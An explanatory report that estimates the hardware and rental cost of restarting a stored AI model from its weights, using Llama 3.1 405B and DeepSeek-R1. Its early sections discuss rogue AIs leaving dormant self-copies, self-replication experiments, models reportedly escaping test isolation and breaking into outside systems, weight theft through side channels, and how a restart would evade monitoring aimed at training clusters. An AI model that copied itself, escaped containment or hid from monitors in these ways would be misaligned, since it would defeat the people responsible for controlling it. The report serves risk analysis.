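# The falling cost of running an old AI model from stored weights

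## Stored weights and the question of restarting them

A trained AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and they don't change unless someone trains the model again. RAND, an American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, so anyone who copies the file has most of what made the model expensive to produce.

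Running the model to get output is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, reports that a token in those models covers 3.94 characters of English on average. At that average, the program has to work through the weights roughly 750 times, once for each token, to write a 500-word answer.

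AMD's *Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-fp8-quark-vllm*, a public copy of one large Llama model, consists of ten files totaling a little over 400 GB, which fit on an ordinary consumer drive. Disks fail, but digital copies are exact, so anyone who keeps a spare can keep the model indefinitely. The same prompt will produce the same next-token probabilities in ten years as it does today, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

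Software and hardware change, so a program written for one generation of chips may need work before it runs on the next. Well-known models have needed little of this work so far. *Llama 3.1 405B*, a documentation page from the cloud company Vultr, gives a single command that starts the 2024 model on eight Nvidia B200 chips, a newer generation than the H100s Meta trained it on. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) simulates recent AMD chips running the same model. An obscure model would presumably need more work.

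### Two example models

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 are good running examples because both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and both are old enough to have a record of what they cost to run. Neither has any connection with a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that no person or organisation controls.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Meta | DeepSeek |
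| Release | 23 July 2024 | 20 January 2025 |
| Total weights | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Weights used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Longest input | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Licence | Meta's own | MIT |

The Llama model is "dense", meaning that every weight is used to produce every token. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek divided the network's largest blocks into 256 "experts", and a small routing component picks eight of them for each token, alongside a shared part that processes every token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging models of this family, about one eighteenth of the weights are in use at any moment. The rest still have to be accessible, because the next token may need different experts.

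Some listings put R1 at 685 billion weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which still included the model in August 2026, attributes the extra 14 billion to an add-on module that predicts several tokens at once.

### Who holds old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a low-cost step. The cost of keeping models available to the public, however, grows roughly in line with the number of models served, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for retiring old ones.

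A company can keep offering a model after retiring it, or bring it back. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026 but kept offering it to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after a public outcry.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. If the company discovered some months after a release that a model was extremely good at designing biological weapons, it would need to shut the model down fast. Thieves might then steal the preserved file, or the model or a related one might smuggle it out. As a compromise, one reader proposed keeping the weights in an offline vault for researchers and permanently deleting them on a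 set date. This would address most of the risk of theft from the archive, but not the risk from copies that had left before the discovery.

Even inside one company, finding every copy of a model's weights is hard. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that developers ordinarily train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with many instances of the weights on different chips, and save many intermediate versions. He adds that someone could extract weights from secure hardware through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its power draw.

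Public repositories hold the open-weight models. DeepSeek distributes R1 through Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that such models "cannot be recalled". If Hugging Face deleted the page, every private download would survive, and nobody keeps a register of those. Altered versions add to the number of copies. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the European think tank CFG, counts thousands of variants on Hugging Face whose makers have removed the safety training.

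A rogue AI might also leave copies of itself on machines it had used. There is less evidence for this, and most of it comes from experiments. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could start a working copy of themselves on a machine they had access to. Outside experiments, there is mainly suspicion. In July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In the blog post *…but have the weights left the server?*, a critic asked OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy of the weights had got out the same way, while admitting that this did not seem all that likely. The request is reasonable but hard to satisfy, because a company that searches its own logs still cannot check everyone else's disks.

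### Why dormant copies matter after a clean-up

A dormant copy is a stored copy of a model's weights that no machine is running. It sends no data and uses no power beyond the disk's, so it is harmless for now but hard to find.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how an AI could restart after a loss of control incident. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where regaining control is costly but possible, he divides the response into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops the incident by cutting off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks or power. Threat neutralisation then removes the AI itself. If responders switch everything back on without removing the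 AI, they face roughly the same danger as before, because whatever survived can start again. Gruetzemacher expects an adversarial AI to prepare for this, and says it might, for example, leave dormant clones on scattered devices. The only sure remedy he sees is to keep some containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected infrastructure outright, and he doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

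Barnett describes a similar difficulty in arms control. He asks whether one government could prove to another that it had deleted a dangerous model, and concludes that nobody yet knows how. Responders cleaning up after a rogue AI have a somewhat easier task because they need to convince only themselves, but they too would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere. Copies are easy to hide, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

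If responders cannot rule out surviving copies, much depends on how hard it is to run one. A person, another AI, or a program that one of them left running for the purpose has to start the copy on suitable hardware. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while running it takes a single cluster of a few. Rules that monitor the giant clusters used for training would therefore miss a restart. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says there is "no single off switch" once copies are running and spreading, and warns that containment gets much harder once self-replication works on cheap hardware.

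### Entry cost and running cost

Revival cost is everything needed to get a dormant copy running and keep it running. It has two parts, and they behave differently.

The entry cost is the price of buying hardware with enough memory to hold and run the model, or of the minimum rental, plus the work of setting it up. Meta's original 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B was too big for one standard server with eight GPUs, so Meta ran it on 16 GPUs across two machines. Someone with only one such server could not run that version at normal speed, even to produce a single sentence. The running cost is the cost of each further hour of operation or million tokens of output.

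If *E* is the entry cost and *R* the running cost per hour, then *T* hours of operation cost *E* + *RT* in total, or *E*/*T* + *R* for each hour. Over a short session the first term dominates. Over a year of continuous use on rented machines it nearly vanishes. (A buyer has already paid for the chips within *E*, so *R* is then mostly electricity and upkeep.)

In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person suggested that Anthropic restart its old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them permanently. The reply was that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would take negligible computing unless the necessary software proved difficult to install. This seems right for a company that already owns the hardware. An outsider would first have to find 16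 GPUs, and that entry cost matters most when the model is restarted only occasionally.

A rogue AI running on hijacked machines would pay neither cost. It would still need to get and keep machines with enough memory, so prices remain a rough guide to how scarce such machines are and how closely their owners watch them.

### The same file or the same performance

"The cost of running an old model" can mean two things. The fixed-weights cost is the cost of running one particular model, unchanged, as the years pass. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any model, including newer and smaller ones, reaches a given level of performance.

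Suppose a laboratory releases a model with 32 billion weights that does everything as well as Llama 3.1 405B. At the same precision, it needs about a thirteenth of the memory. Anyone who wants that level of performance can now get it from a much smaller machine, so the fixed-capability price drops steeply on the day of release. The cost of running the old Llama model from a stored file stays the same, because the program still has to use all 405 billion weights for every token and needs the same hardware as before.

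The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published within months of Llama 3.1 405B's release, compares that model's base version with the DeepSeek base model later used to make R1. The DeepSeek model did much better on mathematics, code and multilingual tests while using one eleventh as many weights per token. Reaching that level of performance therefore took less arithmetic per token, but running the stored Llama weights took as much as before. The newer model also has more weights to store, 671 billion against 405 billion, so entry cost can rise even as running cost falls.

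The fixed-weights cost is the relevant one for a dormant copy of a rogue AI, because the copy is a particular system with whatever goals and habits its training gave it. A cheaper model of equal skill from another laboratory is a different system. An AI could in principle train a smaller successor to imitate it, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's output to train models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights. But this requires preparation before the clean-up or computing power after it, and the successor may not behave like the original.

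Applying a headline figure for the falling price of AI performance to a stored model tends to overstate how much cheaper that model has become to restart. Such figures measure the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price among all models that reach a given level. The old model is one of them, so the fixed-capability price can never be higher than the fixed-weights cost if both are calculated the same way. If the old model was the cheapest at its level when it came out, the two measures started equal, and the fixed-capability price has fallen at least as far since then.

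The two measures affect the danger from an old copy in opposite ways. Better chips and software lower the fixed-weights cost, although hardware prices rose during 2026, and each reduction lets more people run the model on more machines. Meanwhile, the old model gains no capability after training ends, while the newer models available to defenders and competitors keep improving. A copy that only a well-funded company could run at first may later be affordable for a hobbyist, but by then the people trying to stop it will have much stronger models.

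## How much hardware a stored model needs

A few numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the cost of reviving a model. The model's size in memory determines which machines can run it, and therefore most of the cost of getting started. The running cost depends on the machines' hourly cost and how many tokens they produce in an hour.

### Memory for the weights

A byte is eight bits, so the weights take up

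*memory in bytes* = *number of weights* × *bits per weight* ÷ 8.

Meta's original version of Llama 3.1 405B uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight, for a total of 810 GB. Quantization, or storing each weight with fewer bits, shrinks this in proportion, with some loss of quality. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the smallest number of H100s that could hold the weights is their size in GB divided by 80, rounded up.

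| Bits per weight | Llama 3.1 405B | H100s needed | DeepSeek-R1 | H100s needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 810 GB | 11 | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| 8 | 405 GB | 6 | 671 GB | 9 |
| 4 | 203 GB | 3 | 336 GB | 5 |

People generally use more chips than this. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference economics of language models* that the usual way of splitting a model across chips works well only if the number of chips divides the model evenly, and most H100 servers hold eight. The 16-bit Llama therefore goes on 16 chips in two servers, as it did at Meta. The 8-bit version goes on one server, and the 4-bit version goes on half a server.

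A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so the 8-bit Llama leaves 235 GB free. Most of that has a use.

### Memory for the text in progress

When a language model writes a token, it looks back at every earlier token in the conversation. For each of these it needs two lists of numbers, known as keys and values. They don't change once the model has computed them, so the program keeps them in a key-value cache and avoids working them out again for every new token. By Erdil's formula, the cache takes up

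*cache in bytes* = 2 × *layers* × *key-value heads* × *numbers per head* × *tokens* × *conversations* × *bytes per number*.

Layers are the successive stages of the network, and heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. According to Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models, the 405B model has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. Counting both keys and values, that makes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128, or about 258,000, numbers for every token of text. At one byte each, they take up 0.26 MB.

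The cache for a conversation of 2,500 tokens takes about 0.65 GB, and for one of the maximum 128K tokens, about 34 GB. The 235 GB left on the server would hold around 360 of the short conversations but only six of the longest. In practice it would hold slightly fewer, because the program also needs memory for intermediate results. Someone running a single conversation can mostly ignore the cache unless the weights only just fit.

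### Speed for one user

Because Llama 3.1 405B is dense, the chips have to read all its weights from memory for every token. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, therefore puts a ceiling on the speed:

*tokens per second* ≤ *memory bandwidth* ÷ *bytes read per token*.

An H100 reads at most 3.3 TB per second, so eight of them read at most 26.4 TB per second. Dividing that by the 8-bit model's 405 GB gives a ceiling of 65 tokens per second. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their rated bandwidth, which would lower the ceiling to 49. Based on these figures, 50 tokens per second looks like a reasonable working assumption.

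Measurements suggest that 50 tokens per second is optimistic for H100s. NVIDIA's *Boosting Llama 3.1 405B Performance up to 1.44x* reports an August 2024 test on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. They produced 49.6 tokens per second for one user, about half the ceiling of 95 set by their memory bandwidth of 38.4 TB per second. NVIDIA later got 56 from the same kind of server with newer software. If eight H100s reached the same shares of their own ceiling, they would produce between 34 and 39.

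Some of the shortfall comes from splitting the model across chips, which have to exchange results twice in every layer. NVIDIA counts 252 exchanges per step for this model. The rest is mostly overhead inside each chip. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, and it reads no weights while it starts and synchronises them.

The overhead is worst when the model is small and the chip is fast. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a model with about 7 billion weights serving one user on four types of NVIDIA chip. The H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower and cheaper chip, reached 79%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, but with the best tuning for each, including quantized weights on the L4, it took 11.8 milliseconds per token and the L4 took 17.4. An expensive chip may therefore be mostly wasted on a lone user with a small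 old model. Llama 3.1 405B needs the memory of several large chips, so running it on one small chip isn't an option.

Long inputs slow the model further. In the August 2024 test, speed fell from 49.6 to 27.2 tokens per second when the input grew from about 2,000 to 120,000 tokens. The cache can't account for much of this drop, because at 120,000 tokens it holds about 31 GB, which adds only 8% to the data the chips read for each token. Processing the input before the model writes anything probably accounts for more of it, since NVIDIA's figures include that time.

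Speculative decoding can exceed this ceiling. A small model or add-on guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one reading of its weights. With a version called Medusa, NVIDIA reports 108 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 405B on eight H200s, above the ceiling of 95 for generating one token at a time.

### From speed to cost

A machine that writes *s* tokens per second writes 0.0036 × *s* million tokens in an hour. So

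*cost per million tokens* = *hourly price* ÷ (0.0036 × *s*).

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the March 2026 price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour, so eight cost $18.80 an hour. At the assumed 50 tokens per second, the server produces 180,000 tokens an hour, and a million tokens cost about $104. At 34 tokens per second, the low end of the estimate from NVIDIA's tests, a million tokens cost about $154.

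These figures are far above what a company serving the public would pay per token on the same machine, because the company would produce many more tokens for the same $18.80 an hour.

### Batching

The chips read 405 GB of weights to produce one token for one user. If fifty users are waiting, the program can read the weights once and apply them to all fifty conversations, producing fifty tokens in little more time than one takes. This is called batching, and it is the main reason a busy host pays much less per token than someone running the model for a single user.

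Erdil's simplest model shows how far the saving goes. For a dense model on a single chip, the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

*reading time* = *bytes of weights* ÷ (*bandwidth* × *conversations*)

*arithmetic time* = 2 × *number of weights* ÷ *operations per second*.

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The conversations share a single reading of the weights, but each needs its own arithmetic. With only a few conversations, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so another conversation adds almost nothing to the cost. On an H100, by Erdil's figures for the chip, the two times become equal at around 300 conversations. Beyond that, adding more makes everyone wait longer and doesn't lower the cost per conversation.

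A server with eight H100s would produce almost 20,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B if it reached that point without any other losses. Real servers fall well short, since the caches fill the memory, the chips have more data to exchange as the batch grows, and every new input takes processing time. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, collected benchmark results for the 8-bit model on eight fully loaded H100s. They range from 370 to 4,572 tokens per second, depending mainly on the length of the text. At $18.80 an hour they work out as follows:

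| Use of the server | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One user, estimated from H200 tests | 34 | $154 |
| One user, assumed | 50 | $104 |
| Fully loaded, 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out | 370 | $14.10 |
| Fully loaded, 500 in and 2,000 out, lower result | 2,050 | $2.55 |
| Fully loaded, 500 in and 2,000 out, higher result | 3,662 | $1.43 |
| Fully loaded, 128 in and 2,048 out | 4,572 | $1.14 |

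A cautious estimate for a busy host handling short conversations is therefore about 2,000 tokens per second, or about $2.60 per million tokens. Serving a single user costs $104 per million, 40 times as much. With very long inputs, the difference is less than tenfold.

Erdil's full model, which includes communication between chips and assumes speculative decoding, suggests that a busy server can still answer users quickly. Its selected set-up for this AI model on eight H100s runs 58 conversations at once, each at 61 tokens per second. The cost is $1.31 per million tokens at $2 per chip-hour, or about $1.54 at $2.35. These figures are calculated, and real software may not match them.

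Hosts still have to trade speed against cost. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares the choice to one between a city bus and a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, though the bus spreads that cost over dozens of passengers. In one configuration reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

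Batching also needs spare memory, so the cheapest hardware that can hold a model is often a poor choice for serving it. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the example model, takes up 70 GB at 8 bits and just fits on one H100. In a test with short inputs and long outputs, NVIDIA measured 912 tokens per second on one H100 and 6,170 on two. The second chip doubled the hardware's price but multiplied output by nearly seven, because almost all the memory it added was free for caches.

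The lone operator in the table runs one conversation at a time, but a restarted AI might run many at once. A server that can run one conversation with Llama 3.1 405B can run dozens simultaneously. An operator with plenty of parallel work, such as writing to many people or trying many approaches to a problem, would pay close to the busy host's price even with no customers. The $104 figure applies to work in which each step depends on the one before it.

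### What the hourly price leaves out

The $2.35 is a contract price. At that rate, eight H100s cost about $165,000 for a full year, and according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, contracts of this kind typically require 25% in advance, or about $41,000. The renter also pays for hours when the server is idle, so someone who uses it for an hour a day pays 24 times as much per token as someone who uses it around the clock.

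Renting by the hour avoids the commitment but costs more, and it isn't always possible. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. From 1 October, the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour per H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, eight cost $36 an hour, or $200 per million tokens for a single user at 50 tokens per second. Other prices that month were lower. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 and a transaction price of $2.74. The hourly price for a short restart could easily be 50% above the contract price, and perhaps double it.

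### DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model

DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but memory has to hold them all, because fetching experts from disk as needed would be very slow. At 8 bits per weight, the weights take up 671 GB, slightly too much for a server with eight H100s. They fit on eight H200s, which have 141 GB each, with 457 GB to spare.

A single user gets the full speed benefit of reading less data per token. The chips read about 37 GB per token, compared with 405 GB for Llama, so the maximum speed on eight H200s is over 1,000 tokens per second rather than 95.

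Real machines run far below such a ceiling, because the delays inside and between chips don't shrink as the reading time does. SemiAnalysis works through a similar case, GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, generating each token requires reading about 21 GB, which gives a ceiling of 3,047 tokens per second on eight B200s. The best result from conventional software in SemiAnalysis' data was 256 tokens per second. A specialised program called TileRT reached 494 at 8 bits per weight, but only by serving one request at a time.

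For a busy host the arithmetic is different, because different conversations call on different experts. If the model has *s* times as many experts as it uses for each token, and the choices are random and independent, Erdil calculates that a batch of *b* conversations needs a fraction

1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

of the experts at each step. DeepSeek-R1 picks eight experts out of 256, so *s* is 32. One conversation uses about 3% of the experts, ten use 27%, and a hundred use 96%. With a hundred users, the chips read nearly the whole model at every step, as they would with a dense model. The host still saves a great deal of arithmetic, and it shares the reading among all the users.

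DeepSeek's key-value cache is also smaller, because it stores the keys and values in compressed form. Erdil puts it at 512 numbers per layer for each token, compared with 2,048 for Llama 3.1 405B. The compression adds arithmetic but leaves memory free for more conversations.

SemiAnalysis' contract price of $2.35 an hour is for an H100, so pricing R1 on H200s takes another assumption. Nebius charges 20% more for an H200 than for an H100, and applying the same ratio gives $2.82 an hour, or $22.56 for eight. NVIDIA measured about 1,620 tokens per second for each H200 with inputs and outputs of 1,024 tokens, using an updated R1 of the same size. That is nearly 13,000 tokens per second for the eight-GPU server, or about $0.48 per million tokens. For Llama on eight H100s, at almost the same text lengths, the cost is $1.76 per million tokens, based on benchmarks collected by Oviedo and colleagues.

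The same collection includes a much lower result for R1 of 886 tokens per second at the same lengths on ten H100s, which would cost over $7 per million tokens. The ten H100s have only 129 GB free for caches, but a fifteenfold difference in output seems too large for memory alone to explain. Less mature software is a likely cause, and NVIDIA's higher figure is probably the better guide to what a capable operator can now achieve.

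The estimate for a single user is rougher. If R1 generates 100 tokens per second on eight H200s, it costs $63 per million tokens. Llama, at its measured 49.6 tokens per second, costs $126 on the same machine. The assumed 100 may be too high, because the fastest conventional 8-bit result SemiAnalysis reports for GLM-5 with 8,000-token inputs is 114 tokens per second, on newer B300s.

R1 is cheaper to run than Llama 3.1 405B but needs more hardware to get started. At 8 bits, eight H100s can run Llama at normal speed but not R1.

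### Electricity

The hourly price of rented chips includes electricity, but an owner pays for it separately. Oviedo and colleagues put the maximum draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW and its typical draw under heavy use at about 70% of that. Cooling and other data-centre overheads usually add between 5% and 40%. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a busy server costs between 75 cents and a dollar an hour, including overheads.

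Electricity costs around 5% of the $18.80 rental price, so it has little influence on a renter's decision. It matters much more to an owner, whose running cost is low but mostly electricity. At 2,000 tokens per second, that cost is 10 to 14 cents per million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, it is $4 to $6 per million, assuming the server draws as much power as it would fully loaded. A server left on but idle draws 2.7 kW, which costs the owner about $2,400 a year before cooling.

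Oviedo and colleagues argue that many published estimates of AI's energy use are 4 to 20 times too high because they come from set-ups without batching or efficient serving software. For Llama 3.1 70B, for example, they estimate 0.09 watt-hours per query in a large deployment, while one of the measurements they criticise implies 1.01. They are right about large commercial services, but a hobbyist or small group restarting an old model would have a set-up much like the ones they criticise, so the higher numbers may be closer.

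Supplying enough electricity can be more of an obstacle than paying for it. At full load, a server with eight H100s draws several times what an ordinary household socket can deliver, so the entry cost includes cooling and heavier wiring.

### Steps and slopes

Entry cost falls in steps as a model's file shrinks. Llama 3.1 405B needs two H100 servers at 16 bits and one at 8 bits. Shrinking the 8-bit file from 405 GB to 390 GB would save nothing on an eight-chip server, because the operator would still have to rent all eight chips. Shrinking it to 203 GB halves the number of H100s needed and lets the model run on two H200s, where NVIDIA ran it at 21.6 tokens per second. Chips with more memory can also reduce the number of servers needed. At 8 bits, R1 doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s but does fit on one with eight H200s.

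Running cost changes smoothly by comparison. Each token costs 9% less if new software makes the same machine 10% faster, and 10% more if the machine's hourly price rises by 10%.

A cheaper machine can lower or raise the running cost, depending on how heavily it is used. For a lone user, the two H200s produce 10.8 tokens per second per chip, compared with 6.2 on eight H200s at 8 bits, so each token costs over 40% less. For a busy host, each token costs more on the pair. With every chip fully loaded and the same text lengths, NVIDIA got 38 tokens per second per chip from the pair and 58 from the set of eight, largely because the pair has much less room for caches. The smallest machine that holds an old model therefore suits someone running one copy for light use better than it suits a business.

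The minimum amount of hardware a customer must rent can also rise, even when the model needs no more memory than before. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that some of the largest specialist cloud companies had stopped renting out single servers, which raised the minimum for their customers.

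## Hardware prices: a long decline and the rise of 2026

For about twenty years, each new generation of chips gave buyers more computing per dollar. Anyone restarting an old model benefits from newer chips that can do more, but in 2026 most chips cost more to buy or rent than they did a year earlier, including some that had been on the market for years.

### Computing per dollar

Price-performance is the amount of computing performance a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that price-performance grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years, and the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by about a third each year.

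Epoch used sales and price estimates for 24 chips from six companies. For each quarter it calculated

*performance per dollar* = total of (*performance* × *units sold*) ÷ total of (*price* × *units sold*).

Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise a chip's measured performance. Chips with larger sales get more weight, and all prices are in 2025 dollars.

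The growth was only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, because buyers spent most of their money on H100s throughout that period. It then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as they moved to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200 and B300. A three-year trend with one big change of generation is sensitive to its start and end dates. Comparing only the first and last quarters, for example, gives about 40% a year.

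Very little of the gain came from chips getting cheaper after launch. Epoch assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, its performance per dollar rose by about 25% over that period. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. An operator therefore has to move to newer chips to get most of the gain.

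Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives the same figures, 49% and 1.7 years. It shows the same analysis, so it isn't an independent check. The data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the price rises.

An older Epoch AI analysis, of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, found slower growth:

| GPUs | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 470 | 2.46 years | 33% |
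| 26 used in machine-learning research | 2.07 years | 40% |
| 57 with the best price-performance in some month | 2.95 years | 26% |

There are several reasons for the difference. The older analysis gives every GPU model equal weight, however few people bought it, while the newer one weights chips by how much was spent on them. The older one also measures 32-bit arithmetic, so it misses the early gains from Tensor Cores, which NVIDIA began adding to its data-centre chips in 2017. These speed up the matrix arithmetic used in AI, but at first they worked only at 16 bits. The newer analysis ends just after a change of chip generation. It also prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at close to what the companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look better than they would to an outside buyer.

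The true difference may be small, because the older estimate's interval for machine-learning GPUs (1.54 to 3.13 years) overlaps with the newer one's (1.4 to 2.3 years).

### Memory per dollar

All of these figures measure peak arithmetic. Memory size and bandwidth, which matter more for running an old model, have improved much more slowly.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips released up to 2025, starting in the mid-2000s, and fitted an exponential trend to each measure:

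| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | |

At these rates, the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys doubles every two years, while the amount of memory doubles every eight and the bandwidth every nine. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so memory per dollar has improved somewhat faster in real terms. Launch prices are hard to find for some chips.

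By Epoch's figures, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar. The B300, also from the Blackwell generation, has 270 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for the P100. If the B300 costs about as much as the GB300, memory per dollar has only roughly tripled in nine years.

Each chip does hold much more than it used to, which reduces the number of chips a stored model needs. These are the smallest numbers that could hold the 8-bit weights of the two example models:

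| Chip | Year | Memory | For Llama 3.1 405B | For DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 GB | 26 | 42 |
| V100 | 2018 | 32 GB | 13 | 21 |
| A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 6 | 9 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 6 | 9 |
| B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 3 | 4 |
| B300 | 2025 | 270 GB | 2 | 3 |

The saving in money is smaller than the table suggests, because each newer chip costs more.

Chips' arithmetic speed has also outgrown their memory bandwidth, by about 32% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The number of conversations a chip must handle at once for arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights therefore grows by about 32% a year too. A busy host can fill those larger batches and get most of the benefit of a new chip, but a lone user gets little more than the extra bandwidth, so 8% a year is a better guide to their savings than 49%.

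### Rents in 2025 and 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies that buy or rent out computing. In April, the price ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint of $2.40. In 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

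Over the same months, the composite index that SemiAnalysis calculates from short-term and contract prices hardly moved. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, and Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts it at $2.75 on 14 September. The most likely explanation is that the discount on long contracts shrank. A one-year contract cost 40% less than the composite price in October 2025, but only 16% less by March. H100 rents are still far below their peak of more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023.

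Newer chips became more expensive by every available measure, though by very different amounts. Much of the data comes from Ornn, which publishes price indexes for computing. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Tunguz also reports that the B200 initially cost $0.28 more than the H200, which implies an H200 price of about $2.03. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* reports that the B200 had reached $8.77 by 20 October. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* gives an Ornn transaction price of $6.53 for the H200 late in the year.

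Silicon Data, another price tracker, recorded a far smaller increase for the B200, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. This is partly because Silicon Data's figures stop in August. They also start higher, at just under $5 in January, more than double Ornn's price in early March. Ornn tracks spot prices, which swing more than the rates in longer agreements.

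| Chip | Type of price | Earlier | Latest | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | One-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.40 (April 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Composite | $2.84 (October 2025) | $2.75 (September 2026) | Zeoli |
| H100 | Nebius list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | Asianet Newsable |
| H200 | Nebius list price | $4.50 (September 2026) | $5.40 (October 2026) | Asianet Newsable |
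| H200 | Ornn | $2.03 (March 2026) | $6.53 (late 2026) | Sen |
| B200 | Ornn | $2.31 (March 2026) | $8.77 (October 2026) | Tunguz |
| B200 | Silicon Data | Just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| B200 | Nebius list price | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) | Asianet Newsable |
| B300 | Nebius list price | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) | Asianet Newsable |

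Eight H200s, which can hold DeepSeek-R1, cost about $52 an hour at $6.53 each, more than twice the $22.56 estimated from the March contract price.

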